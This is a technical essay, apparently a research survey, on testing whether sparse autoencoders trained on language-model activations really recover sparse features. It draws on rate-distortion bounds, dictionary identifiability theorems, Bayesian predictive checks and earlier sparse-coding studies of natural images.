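A different approach is to ask how low an SAE's error could be on data without any features. As noted earlier, an unlimited number of latents would bring it to zero. Jeong and Kim (2009) prove in *Sparse Linear Representation* that a finite number can be enough, because every signal is essentially sparse in a well-chosen dictionary whose size grows exponentially with the dimension, however small the exponent.

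We can use rate-distortion theory to judge whether 65,536 directions are many in 2,304 dimensions, because it gives the smallest possible error for a description of a given number of bits. The error floor below is again a calculation, which assumes isotropic Gaussian data, 50 active latents and about 5 bits of useful precision per coefficient.

1. There are about 2⁵⁸⁶ ways to choose 50 latents from 65,536, so the choice carries at most 586 bits.
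2. The coefficients add 50 × 5 = 250 bits, for a total of 836.
3. Dividing by 2,304 gives R = 0.363 bits per dimension.
4. No code with R bits per dimension can reduce the FVU of an isotropic Gaussian below 2^(−2R), which is 0.60 here.

The assumed precision of the coefficients hardly matters. *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) proves a bound that holds for any dictionary of a given size, even with unlimited precision. For these sizes it gives a slightly higher floor of 0.63. Using 50 fixed directions would leave 98 percent of the variance unexplained, so most of the improvement comes from choosing different latents for different inputs. By the same bound, reaching an FVU of 0.1 with 50 active latents would take a dictionary of more than 10²² latents.

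At these sizes, an SAE with an FVU of 0.3 must be using some structure that isotropic noise lacks, but that structure could just be the covariance. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a code can exploit this. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance in turn. For some level θ, the best Gaussian code leaves an error of θ in each component whose variance exceeds θ and does not encode the rest. It needs ½ log₂(λᵢ/θ) bits for each component it encodes. The table applies this rule to 836 bits and four possible spectra. The last column gives the error of a simpler code that always uses the first 50 principal components.

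| Variance of the nth component | Lowest possible FVU with 836 bits | FVU of the first 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all n | 60% | 98% |
| Proportional to 1/√n | 51% | 87% |
| Proportional to 1/n | 20% | 46% |
| Proportional to 1/n² | 0.2% | 1.2% |

An SAE can implement the simpler code with an L0 of 50 by giving each component two latents, one for each sign. If the spectrum falls as 1/n, the best SAE for Gaussian data would therefore have an FVU between 20 and 46 percent. Assuming 8 bits per coefficient instead of 5 reduces the lower bound only from 20 to 18 percent. An FVU of 30 percent might therefore be unremarkable for Gaussian vectors with this covariance, although it would be impossible for isotropic noise.

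This makes the covariance-matched Gaussian a fairer baseline than isotropic noise. It has the same mean and covariance as the activations but no other structure. The comparison still requires training the same SAE on both the activations and the Gaussian data, because a trained SAE may be well above the floor.

If the SAE reconstructs real activations much better than the matched Gaussian, the activations have structure beyond their covariance. That structure could be sparse features, but it could also be clusters, curved surfaces or variation in overall scale. Sparse codes can also describe Gaussian data well. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012) proves that *sparse regression codes*, a family of codes built from sparse combinations of dictionary vectors, reach the theoretical optimum for independent Gaussian data at rates above 1.15 bits per sample.

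### When a dictionary is unique

Even if the activations are exactly sparse, the data can't determine the order of the features or the scale of their directions, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficient leaves the activations unchanged. If the coefficients were independent Gaussians with equal variance, the ambiguity would be much worse, because any rotation of the coefficients would produce the same distribution of activations. Sparsity can remove this rotational ambiguity, and Klindt and colleagues use it that way. Identifiability theory shows that networks trained for classification recover latent features up to a linear mixture, and sparse coding is then supposed to separate the mixture.

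Uniqueness involves two problems, and the first is whether an activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. The answer depends on the dictionary's spark, which *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) defines as the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If two different k-sparse codes give the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and the dictionary maps it to zero. No such difference exists if the spark is larger than 2k. The three directions in a plane at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so only codes with one active feature are guaranteed to be unique.

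The other problem is whether the dictionary is unique. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that it is, up to order and scale, if its spark exceeds 2k and the data contain enough sufficiently varied codes. Any other dictionary of the same size that fits every data point with k active features, to within a small error, then differs from the original by at most an amount proportional to that error, after reordering and rescaling. The paper also shows that almost every dictionary meets the spark condition when d is at least 2k, which allows up to 1,152 active features for d = 2,304.

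The theorem is hard to apply. The number of samples that Garfinkle and Hillar prove sufficient is m(k − 1) times the number of ways to choose k features from m, plus m. For k = 50 and m = 65,536, that is about 10¹⁸³. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. There is also no known efficient way to check its conditions in general. The theorem also requires the error to be small. In one of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples, the features are perpendicular and active one at a time with strength 1. If the permitted error is 0.71 of an activation's length, which is half of its energy, a single direction halfway between two features can replace both.

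### What a good SAE fit leaves open

Results for SAEs must also account for the encoder and its training. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritise getting the same features from repeated training runs, adopts the classical conditions on spark and varied coefficients. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a theorem that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has a spark above 2k, which makes its features unique. The argument is that if the encoder recovers every k-sparse code from the activation it decodes to, two different codes can't produce the same activation. But perfect reconstruction of a dataset guarantees such recovery only for the codes that occur in it, and SAEs on language models don't reach zero error.

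A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct an activation with zero error and still get its features wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, in which the second and third point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's code is 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the activation perfectly but omits the third feature and makes the second, which is actually the strongest, weaker than the first. Cui and colleagues prove that the best SAE is unique and recovers the true features when the probability that a feature is inactive approaches 1. In that limit, nearly every activation with any active feature has exactly one. Their proof assumes independent features whose directions never have positive overlap, and it doesn't settle what happens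 with dozens of active features.

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without reference to true features. They call SAEs nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data produce approximately the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. Learning the same directions does not guarantee the same codes. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents on some inputs.

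Their positive theorem replaces restricted isometry with a condition that one can estimate from data. The condition covers only the combined active latents of any two inputs that occur, rather than every possible set of k latents. The dictionary must nearly preserve the length of every coefficient vector on such a combined set, which prevents two different observed codes from having almost the same reconstruction. The theorem also requires latents to vary in strength and in combination, so no two latents may always appear together. Two SAEs that meet these conditions and reconstruct almost every input with low error have similar dictionaries and codes, and the difference shrinks to zero with the error.

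Nelson and colleagues then trained several variants, each with 40 active latents, repeatedly on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They matched the latents of each pair of runs and divided the number active in both by the number active in either.

| SAE variant | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active latents | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
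| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Also penalises near-dependence | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Also uses a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The variant with the lowest error was the least stable, so choosing the SAE with the best fit would have meant choosing the one whose latents changed most from run to run. An overlap of 0.38 means that only about 22 of the 40 active latents matched between two runs. The same variant had the lowest error and the least overlap on DINOv2, an image model. On synthetic data with a known dictionary it was almost perfectly stable, so Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of training it on real activations rather than to the encoder's design.

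Some ambiguity may come from the activations themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a continuous concept can be represented either by a few directions that span its whole range or by many latents that each cover a small part of it. Jeong and Kim say more generally that approximation, unlike recovery, has no true code, and that a good dictionary should offer several codes with similar errors. If activations allow several such representations, runs would be expected to disagree, but poor training could also cause disagreement.

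Agreement between runs would be better evidence of structure, though not necessarily of the right dictionary. Every run might learn combinations of features, as in the example of the coloured shapes. Covariance alone could also make runs agree on the leading principal components. Shi and colleagues list theorems that guarantee recovery of the true directions, but each needs further assumptions. One covers an SAE variant on activations from a specified generative model. Another assumes the algorithm can choose the inputs to an unknown function and observe its noisy outputs, which is more access than a dataset of activations provides.

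Researchers can also change the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers strongly overlapping directions probably unavoidable in large language models, and describes work that trains a language model jointly with an SAE while forcing the decoder directions to be perpendicular. Each activation then has a unique code that an SAE can recover reliably. But this training imposes the sparse linear model, so success with such a network is not evidence about the activations of ordinary networks.

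## How statisticians check a fitted model

A standard way to test whether a fitted model could have produced the data is to simulate new data from the model and look for ways the real data differ. This is called a predictive check, and it is part of model criticism, the wider search for a model's faults. An SAE reconstructs activations but doesn't generate new ones, so researchers have to add a distribution for its latents and another for the noise before they can run a predictive check on it.

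### Simulating data from the model

*The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) explains that a predictive check applies a chosen function to the data to get a single number, the discrepancy, and tests whether that number could plausibly have come from the model. The p-value is the share of datasets simulated from the model whose discrepancy is at least as large as the real one. A p-value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect.

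George Box gave the reasoning behind such checks in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A Bayesian model is a joint distribution of a dataset y and unknown parameters θ, and it splits into two factors:

p(y, θ) = p(y) · p(θ | y)

The posterior, p(θ | y), gives the plausible parameter values if the model is right. The predictive distribution, p(y), gives the data we would expect under the model, so comparing it with the observed data can show that the model is wrong. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) concludes that researchers should use the posterior only if checks of the predictive distribution have not discredited the model.

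Box's check draws the parameters from their prior, so a vague prior can make a model that fits well look wrong. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) gives an example with 100 observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The prior allows any mean between −100,000 and 100,000. The observations average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. In about 90 percent of datasets simulated from this prior, the largest absolute value is above 10,000, so 8.1 looks far too small, even though the normal model fits well.

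*Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) used the posterior instead. In the example, the simulated means lie close to 5.1, and 149 of 1,000 simulated datasets have a largest value above 8.1, which gives a p-value of 15 percent. Gelman and colleagues extended the method to discrepancies that depend on the parameters as well as the data. For each posterior draw of θ, they simulate a dataset and compute the discrepancy for the real and the simulated data. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated discrepancy is larger.

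Their motivating problem resembles the sparse linear model. In a brain scan, detectors record counts in 22,464 bins. The expected counts are a known matrix times an unknown image, plus a known correction. The image has more pixels than there are bins, and no pixel can be negative. The best-fitting image had a squared error, scaled by the expected noise, of about 30,000. It should have been at most about 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. But if a better model had reduced the error to 22,000, nobody could have used a standard table to judge the fit, because it is unclear how many free parameters a nonnegative image has. One can avoid this problem by simulating datasets from the model, fitting each in the same way, and seeing what errors result. An SAE's FVU should be checked in the same way, because an FVU of 0.3 means little without knowing what the SAE would score on data from the model.

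Gelman and colleagues use these checks to find out where a model fails, since they assume that almost every model is wrong somewhere. They recommend choosing discrepancies that matter for the model's intended use. In one of their examples, models that fitted a sample's total poorly gave bad estimates of the population total but could give excellent estimates of the median.

### Using the data twice

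The posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, so it can miss a poor fit. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) show this in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* by fitting a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean, and using the sample mean as the discrepancy. With many observations, the posterior centres on the sample mean, and so do the simulated means. The p-value therefore approaches 0.5 whatever the data look like, even if they come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

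A holdout predictive check fits the model to one part of the data and computes the real discrepancy on the other. When a Gaussian model is fitted to Gaussian data, the means of the two parts get closer as the sample grows, as the model predicts. With Cauchy data they don't, so the check rejects the model with a probability that approaches 1. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, the holdout check detected overfitting that the posterior predictive check missed. Rescaling the posterior predictive p-values so that a correct model yields every value equally often did not help, because the original p-values contained no information about the misfit.

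Andrew Gelman does not regard using the same data to fit and check a model as a flaw. In remarks reproduced in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), he argues that a check with little power identifies an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. Whether or not the double use is a flaw, a low reconstruction error on training activations is weak evidence for the sparse linear model, since SAE training minimises that error. Holding out data has little downside here. Moran and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset can reduce the power of a check, but a language model can produce as many new activations as needed.

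### Checking the latents

*Model Criticism in Latent Space* (Seth, Murray and Williams, 2017) compares the model's latent variables with their prior instead of comparing datasets. Suppose the model draws latents z from a prior and then draws a data point x given z. The posterior p(z | x) describes the latents that could have produced x. If the model is right, drawing one z from each data point's posterior and pooling the draws gives a sample from the prior. This works because (x, z) has the same joint distribution whether one draws x or z first.

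Seth and colleagues applied the method to 50,000 patches of photographs, each 8 × 8 pixels, with a linear model that had 16 latents. They tried three priors:

- *Independent Gaussian latents.* The pooled draws were more concentrated around zero than the prior, and the spread of one latent depended on the value of another.
- *Independent Laplace latents.* This is the prior that corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty, and it failed in similar ways.
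- *Gaussian latents with a shared random scale.* For each patch, the model picks one of eight variances and uses it for all 16 latents. This matched the pooled draws well, including the dependence between latents.

The best of the three models has no preferred feature directions, because rotating its latents leaves their distribution unchanged. Variation in overall scale can therefore produce coefficients with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, without any sparse features. Tests on neural activations need to rule out the same explanation.

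This check can't be applied directly to an SAE, because the encoder returns one code per activation rather than a posterior distribution. Pooled point estimates don't follow the prior even when the model is correct. For example, suppose a single latent has variance 1 and is observed with noise of variance ¼. The best estimate is 0.8 times the observation, and these estimates have variance 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the uncertainty about each latent, which a posterior draw would restore. The mismatch is more obvious with a Laplace prior because of the exact zeros described earlier. If a histogram of SAE latents differs from the assumed prior, the only reason may therefore be that the encoder gives point estimates.

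### Tests that choose their own discrepancy

A researcher can miss a fault by choosing the wrong discrepancies. A two-sample test instead searches for a difference between real and simulated data. Seth and colleagues describe one by Lloyd and Ghahramani that uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = the largest value of (average of f over real data − average of f over simulated data)

The maximum is over a large class of smooth functions f. The function that achieves the maximum, called the witness function, is high where real data are more common than simulated data and low where real data are less common, so it also shows where the model fails.

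Estimates of the MMD work badly in high dimensions, so Lloyd and Ghahramani recommend reducing the dimension first. For activations, this could remove the evidence of sparsity. As calculated earlier, 50 active features produce an excess kurtosis of only 0.06 along a random direction, so a random projection could make sparse activations look almost the same as Gaussian vectors.

Another way to compare real and simulated activations, without the projection, is to train a classifier to distinguish them and measure its accuracy on new examples, half of each kind. If the distributions are identical, the expected accuracy is 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 test examples. However, the accuracy depends on the classifier, and a high value may reflect a trivial difference, such as simulated activation vectors that are slightly too short. The method is most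 useful for comparing several models of the activations with the same classifier.

### Turning an SAE into a model that can be checked

Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, provide the closest template for an SAE. They consider models whose users first learn a latent representation and afterwards estimate how the latents are distributed. Adapted to an SAE, the procedure has five steps:

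1. Divide the documents into three groups. Train the SAE on activations from the first group, estimate the distributions of latents and noise on the second, and keep the third for the check. The second group should be much larger than the third, so that errors in the estimated distributions don't look like misfit.
2. Choose a distribution for the latents. In the simplest version, each latent is active with its observed frequency, independently of the others, and takes a strength at random from those observed when it was active.
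3. Draw codes from this distribution and decode them.
4. Add noise with the same variance as the residuals. Noise that is equally strong in every direction tests the claim that the noise is unstructured. If the noise instead copies the residuals' full covariance, that part of the claim goes untested.
5. Compute each discrepancy on the held-out activations and on many simulated sets of the same size.

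Step 2 largely determines what the check can find. It could draw a whole code at random from the codes of real activations, instead of drawing each latent independently. Dutta and Moran call the distribution of such codes the aggregated posterior. They tested this on a simple linear model with two Gaussian latents, using 500 simulated datasets. When the true latents formed two clusters, the model almost always failed the check if latents were sampled from the Gaussian prior, but passed at the expected rate if they were sampled from the aggregated posterior. It passed because the data determined the latents accurately, so the codes also contained the clusters.

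Drawing whole codes is a weak check of an SAE. Dutta and Moran point out that if there is no noise and the encoder exactly inverts the decoder, encoding and then decoding returns the original data, so the check passes even with a wrong prior. A complete set of principal components would also pass, although its codes are dense. Drawing whole codes still helps locate a fault. If an SAE fails when latents are drawn independently but passes with whole codes, the problem is in the joint distribution of the latents. If it fails both ways, the problem is in the decoder or the noise. Failing only when latents are drawn independently does not refute the sparse linear model, because features can occur together and still be sparse.

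Dutta and Moran also tried encoding each observation and generating its replicate from that code. The p-values were wrong even for a correct model, because such replicates don't reproduce the variation between independent samples. For a similar reason, the usual evaluation of an SAE, which compares each activation with its own reconstruction, can't replace a predictive check.

Adding independent noise in step 4 causes a further problem, because an SAE's residual can depend on its reconstruction. Suppose an SAE underestimates every feature's strength by 10 percent and makes no other error. The reconstruction then has 81 percent of the activation's variance, and the residual has 1 percent. Adding them as if they were independent gives simulated activations with only 82 percent of the true variance. Correcting the strengths before simulating would remove this problem.

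The lack of a posterior is less of a problem here than in checks of the latents, because a discrepancy can be any function of the activations, including one that runs the encoder. Researchers can encode the simulated activations with the same SAE and compare the resulting codes and residuals with those from the real activations. If the model is right, the encoder's mistakes should affect both sets in the same way.

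Published examples of this full check on an SAE are hard to find, but some work comes close. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known sparse features and matches the average and spread of their lengths to those of a real model's activations, but it does this to score SAEs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds activations from SAE latents and judges them by how the network responds. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes checking after training whether the decoder's spark is more than twice the number of active latents. This check can show that the codes are unique, but not that the model fits.

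### A discrepancy for each claim

No single discrepancy tests the whole sparse linear model. The table proposes one for each of several claims, with another possible cause of failure.

| Claim | Discrepancy | Another possible cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of separate features add up | Spread of the activations' lengths | Features that occur together |
| Features are sparse along their own directions | Kurtosis along directions chosen on other data | A poor estimate of the direction |
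| Features are active independently | How often two latents are active together | Two latents that split one feature |
| One dictionary serves all inputs | FVU for each kind of text | Too little training data of that kind |
| The noise is unstructured | Variance of the residual in each direction | Errors by the encoder |

*Lengths.* In *SynthSAEBench*, the activations have an average length of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, or 18 percent, to match one layer of Pythia-160M. They have 34 active features on average. If the features were active independently, with equal strengths and nearly perpendicular directions, the squared length would be proportional to the number of active features, and the length would vary by only about 9 percent. If the strengths followed an exponential distribution, it would vary by about 20 percent. A simulation with equal strengths could therefore fail to match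 the observed variation in length even if the features were independent, so step 2 uses the observed strengths.

Kurtosis should be measured along directions that come from separate data. These could be decoder directions from another SAE, or the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. The simulation can more easily match the kurtosis along the tested SAE's own decoder directions, because it copies the frequencies and strengths of those latents.

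If the residuals are noise with equal variance in all directions, the principal components of a million samples in 2,304 dimensions should all have variances between about 0.91 and 1.10 times the average. Real residuals with variances outside that range have structure, but it may come from the encoder. Comparing them with the residuals from encoding simulated activations shows whether the encoder explains the structure.

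*Co-activation.* If two latents are independent and each is active on one input in 1,000, both should be active on one input in a million. Even 10 million activations would give only about ten joint occurrences, and 65,536 latents form more than 2 billion pairs. The definition of "active" also has to be the same for every input. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, selects the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so whether a latent is active depends on the other inputs in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) replaces this rule with a fixed threshold for each latent, set so that the latent is active approximately as often as before.

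### The number of active latents

Counting the active latents on each input combines all the pairs into one statistic. Suppose latent i is active with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The count then has mean Σpᵢ and variance Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so its variance can't exceed its mean. If an average of 60 latents are active, the standard deviation is at most √60, or about 7.75, and at most about 1.5 activations in a million should have 100 or more active latents.

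*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses artificial data of this kind, with independent features and an average of 60 active. Checking a real SAE requires only the variance of its counts, but the usual L0 figure gives just their average. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) mention the same comparison of variance with mean in *CriticAL* as a check on Poisson models, which describe counts of independent events.

The count is sensitive to dependence between latents because its variance adds up correlations that are too small to see in any one pair. Suppose an SAE with 65,536 equally frequent latents had a mean count of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The variance would be 400, but independent latents would account for only about 60 of it. An average correlation of less than 0.0001 between pairs would be enough to produce the other 340. These correlations could have a common cause, such as an overall rate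 of activity that varied by about 31 percent from one input to another. A variance this large would rule out independence without showing which latents depend on each other. A variance below the limit for independent latents would not prove independence, since positive and negative correlations can cancel.

This check is uninformative for a TopK SAE, because TopK fixes the number of active latents at k, so the standard deviation of that number is always zero. A simulation with independent latents would fail the check because of the SAE's design, not because of the activations. The number can vary in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, although the SAE's thresholds still affect the result.

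### A million activations reject every model

A predictive check on an SAE will almost certainly give a p-value near zero, because the number of activations is so large. If the model's average for some quantity differs from the true average by δ standard deviations, the test statistic is roughly δ√n, where n is the number of held-out activations. A difference of 0.01 standard deviations gives a statistic of about 1 with 10,000 activations, which is not significant, and about 10 with a million, which is highly significant. In the example with 60 active latents, a test on a million independent activations could reject independence if the number of active latents had a standard deviation of 7.80 instead of at most 7.75, even though that difference is too small to matter.

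Seth and colleagues' results show how sample size affects whether a test rejects a model. For the image patches, their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejected the shared-scale model even though the fit was close. The pooled sample contained 800,000 latents, and with that many independent values the test rejects at the 5 percent level if the gap exceeds about 0.15 percentage points. In another experiment, with at most 543 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the same test failed to reject a model that did not properly capture the upward trend.

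The p-values for activations can also be too small because neighbouring words in a document are related, so a million activations contain less information than a million independent samples. Resampling whole documents gives more realistic error bars, but with enough documents even a tiny misfit becomes statistically significant.

Setting a tolerance in advance is more useful. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) does this for models of behaviour in an experiment. It simulated 2,000 datasets and counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5 percent of the simulated values were within 0.05 of the real one. For an SAE, the tolerance should depend on its use. Someone who treats the active latents as a list of independent features needs the co-activation statistics to match closely, but someone who only wants a compact reconstruction can ignore them.

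Testing many discrepancies raises the chance of a false alarm. Li and colleagues, who use a language model to propose discrepancies, apply a correction that makes each test stricter. Gelman and colleagues see no need for a correction because they treat each discrepancy as a description of some aspect of the fit. With millions of activations, the correction makes little difference, because tiny misfits would be statistically significant even under the stricter threshold.

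A model's misfit is easier to judge when compared with a rival model's. For activations, the rivals should include the covariance-matched Gaussian and a version of it with a random overall scale, because neither has sparse feature directions. Suppose the excess kurtosis along some held-out direction is 1.0, and the SAE-based model gives 0.8. A test on a large sample would reject the SAE-based model. But if the Gaussian gives 0 and the random-scale version gives 0.3, the SAE-based model is much closer to the data than either. If the random-scale version also gives 0.8, this comparison provides no reason to believe in sparse features.

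## How sparse coding of natural images was tested

Researchers have already compared a sparse linear model with a random-scale Gaussian on photographs of natural scenes. They began fitting sparse models to small patches of photographs in the 1990s and spent more than fifteen years measuring how well they fit. The learned directions looked meaningful from the start, but the models described the distribution of patches poorly.

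### Filters like those in visual cortex

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote each patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns, which play the role of feature directions. They minimised

squared reconstruction error + λ · Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here the aᵢ are the coefficients and σ sets their scale. The function S penalizes activity spread over many coefficients more than the same activity concentrated in a few. Three choices of S, including the absolute value that basic SAEs use, gave similar results. The method searched for the best coefficients for each patch without an encoder, and then adjusted the patterns to reduce the average remaining error.

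The method recovered the known sparse parts that made up artificial images, even when those parts overlapped. Olshausen and Field then trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most of the patterns became short stripes, each with its own position, orientation and scale.

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to stripes of this kind, though the match was approximate. The learned patterns covered an average of 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for the cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. Principal components look quite different because they extend over the whole patch. According to Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, many researchers took results like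 these as confirmation that the visual system had evolved to represent natural scenes efficiently.

The coefficients also looked sparse, with a kurtosis of 20. However, an untrained dictionary of random patterns still gave peaked histograms, with a kurtosis of 7, because the search itself favors sparse coefficients. Olshausen and Field did not measure how strongly the coefficients depended on each other or how much probability the model assigned to real patches.

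### How much the right directions gain

The early tests used independent component analysis (ICA), the sparse linear model with as many directions as dimensions, no noise and independent coefficients. ICA learns striped filters similar to those learned by sparse coding, and each image patch has exactly one code, so the patch's probability is easy to compute.

ICA tries to minimise the multi-information, which measures all the statistical dependence between coefficients:

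I(a) = Σ H(aᵢ) − H(a)

H(aᵢ) is the entropy of one coefficient, and H(a) is the joint entropy of all of them. The sum of the H(aᵢ) minus H(a) is zero only if the coefficients are independent. Much of the dependence between pixels is correlation, which whitening removes while giving all directions equal variance. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so ICA can pick the rotation that makes the coefficients as independent as possible. Comparing ICA with a random rotation shows how much the choice of directions matters.

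Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, compared ICA with methods that only remove correlations, using patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels. ICA's gain over these methods was always below 2 percent. Other groups had reported much larger gains, including more than 100 percent for colour images, so Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, repeated the test on the same colour images. Random whitening reduced the multi-information by 4.07 bits per coefficient, and ICA reduced it by another 0.13 bits, or about 3 percent of the total. For grey versions of the images, ICA's share was 2.4 percent. Eichhorn and colleagues could not explain the earlier figure for colour images, because the earlier papers did not make clear how they had estimated it.

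A gain of 3 percent could mean that photographs have little structure beyond correlations, in which case no model could gain much more. To rule this out, Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a spherically symmetric model to the whitened patches. In this model, the probability of a patch depends only on the length of its vector, not its direction. Its two parameters describe the distribution of lengths. ICA has about 10,400 parameters for the colour patches, which have 144 dimensions once the average brightness is removed.

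The table gives the average log-loss on held-out patches. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a patch, so lower values are better.

| Model | Colour, bits per coefficient | Grey, bits per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Whitening along principal components | 1.87 | 1.90 |
| ICA | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Spherically symmetric | 1.67 | 1.65 |

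On grey images, the spherical model improved on random whitening by more than three times as much as ICA did. Photographs therefore have plenty of structure beyond correlations, and a model with independent coefficients could not capture most of what the spherical model captured.

Eichhorn and colleagues also tested independence directly by shuffling each ICA coefficient separately across patches, which preserves each coefficient's histogram but destroys any dependence between coefficients. This amounts to the predictive check with independently drawn latents. If the coefficients had been independent, shuffling would not have changed the distribution of the data. But the shuffled data looked almost Gaussian along random directions, while the real patches had a sharp peak and heavy tails.

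ICA also compressed patches less well than principal components, needing up to 1 bit more per coefficient for the same reconstruction error. This is weaker evidence against sparse coding, because the test rounded every coefficient to a grid instead of keeping only a few coefficients. ICA's directions are not perpendicular, which skews the grid cells and increases the rounding error.

### Shared variance

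After ICA, the outputs of two neighbouring filters can be uncorrelated but still dependent, because they tend to be strong on the same patches. A patch of clear sky gives weak outputs from nearly all filters, and a patch of foliage gives strong outputs from many. The size of one output therefore predicts the variance of the other, but not its sign.

Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, described this with a Gaussian scale mixture:

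a = √v · g

The vector g is Gaussian, and v is a random positive number that multiplies the variance of every coefficient in a neighbourhood. They found that these mixtures accurately describe both the heavy tails of single wavelet coefficients and the dependence between coefficients.

A made-up example shows how v produces both effects. Suppose g has independent entries of variance 1, and v is 0.5 for 90 percent of patches and 5.5 for the other 10 percent, so its average is 1. The average of v² is 3.25, so the excess kurtosis is 3 × 3.25 − 3 = 6.75 along every direction. Any two coefficients are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of 0.26. The high kurtosis comes entirely from differences in contrast between patches.

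Measuring kurtosis along many directions can distinguish a shared variance from independent sparse coefficients. As calculated earlier, independent sparse coefficients look nearly Gaussian along most random directions, whereas a shared variance gives every direction the same high kurtosis. Lyu and Simoncelli ran this test on blocks of filtered photographs, from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels. They compared the real blocks with two artificial versions, one that drew each ICA coefficient independently from its own histogram and one that kept each vector's length but gave it a random direction.

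For the largest blocks, kurtosis was measured along 22.5 million random directions. At every block size, average kurtosis for real photographs was close to that for the randomly directed vectors and far above that for the independent coefficients. But kurtosis varied slightly more between directions than sampling error could explain, so the distribution of real photographs was not perfectly spherical.

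If a shared scale causes the dependence, correcting the scale should remove it. Lyu and Simoncelli whitened the data and then rescaled each vector so that the lengths followed the distribution expected for Gaussian data. This *radial Gaussianization* removed nearly all the multi-information between pairs of filter outputs less than 16 pixels apart. Principal component analysis removed about 20 percent at short distances, and ICA removed no more.

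The result holds only locally. Outputs more than about 32 pixels apart were already almost independent, and forcing them to share a scale could make them more dependent. The advantage of radial Gaussianization over ICA also shrank as the blocks grew. A single contrast value describes a small patch well, but contrast can vary across a large photograph that contains, for example, both sky and foliage.

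### The likelihood of an overcomplete model

ICA has no more directions than dimensions, so its failure could have been due to a dictionary that was too small. Testing a larger dictionary is harder because many codes then produce the same patch. The probability of the patch is an integral over all of them:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | a) p(a) da

Olshausen and Field found the single best code, which does not give this integral. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2008), in *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, argued for comparing models by their marginal likelihood, which automatically penalises needless complexity. But the dictionary size this comparison favours depends on how one approximates the integrals. Studies that used a variational approximation or a fixed Laplace prior had favoured dictionaries with barely more directions than dimensions, while other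 methods, many of them cruder, had often produced much larger ones.

*Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler* (Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge, 2012) sampled many codes for each patch instead of choosing one. It also learned the distribution of each coefficient from the data, as a mixture of ten Gaussians. Most coefficients were extremely sparse, usually close to zero and occasionally large. With these distributions, the model used three to four times as many directions as dimensions. With Laplace coefficients, the learned dictionary was only slightly overcomplete, so the wrong prior had hidden the benefit of extra directions.

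They then estimated the log-likelihood of 10,000 test patches. Higher values are better here.

| Model | 8 × 8 patches, bits per pixel | 16 × 16 patches, bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Sparse linear, as many directions as dimensions | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Sparse linear, four times as many | 1.39 | 1.48 |
| Gaussian scale mixture | 1.41 | 1.47 |
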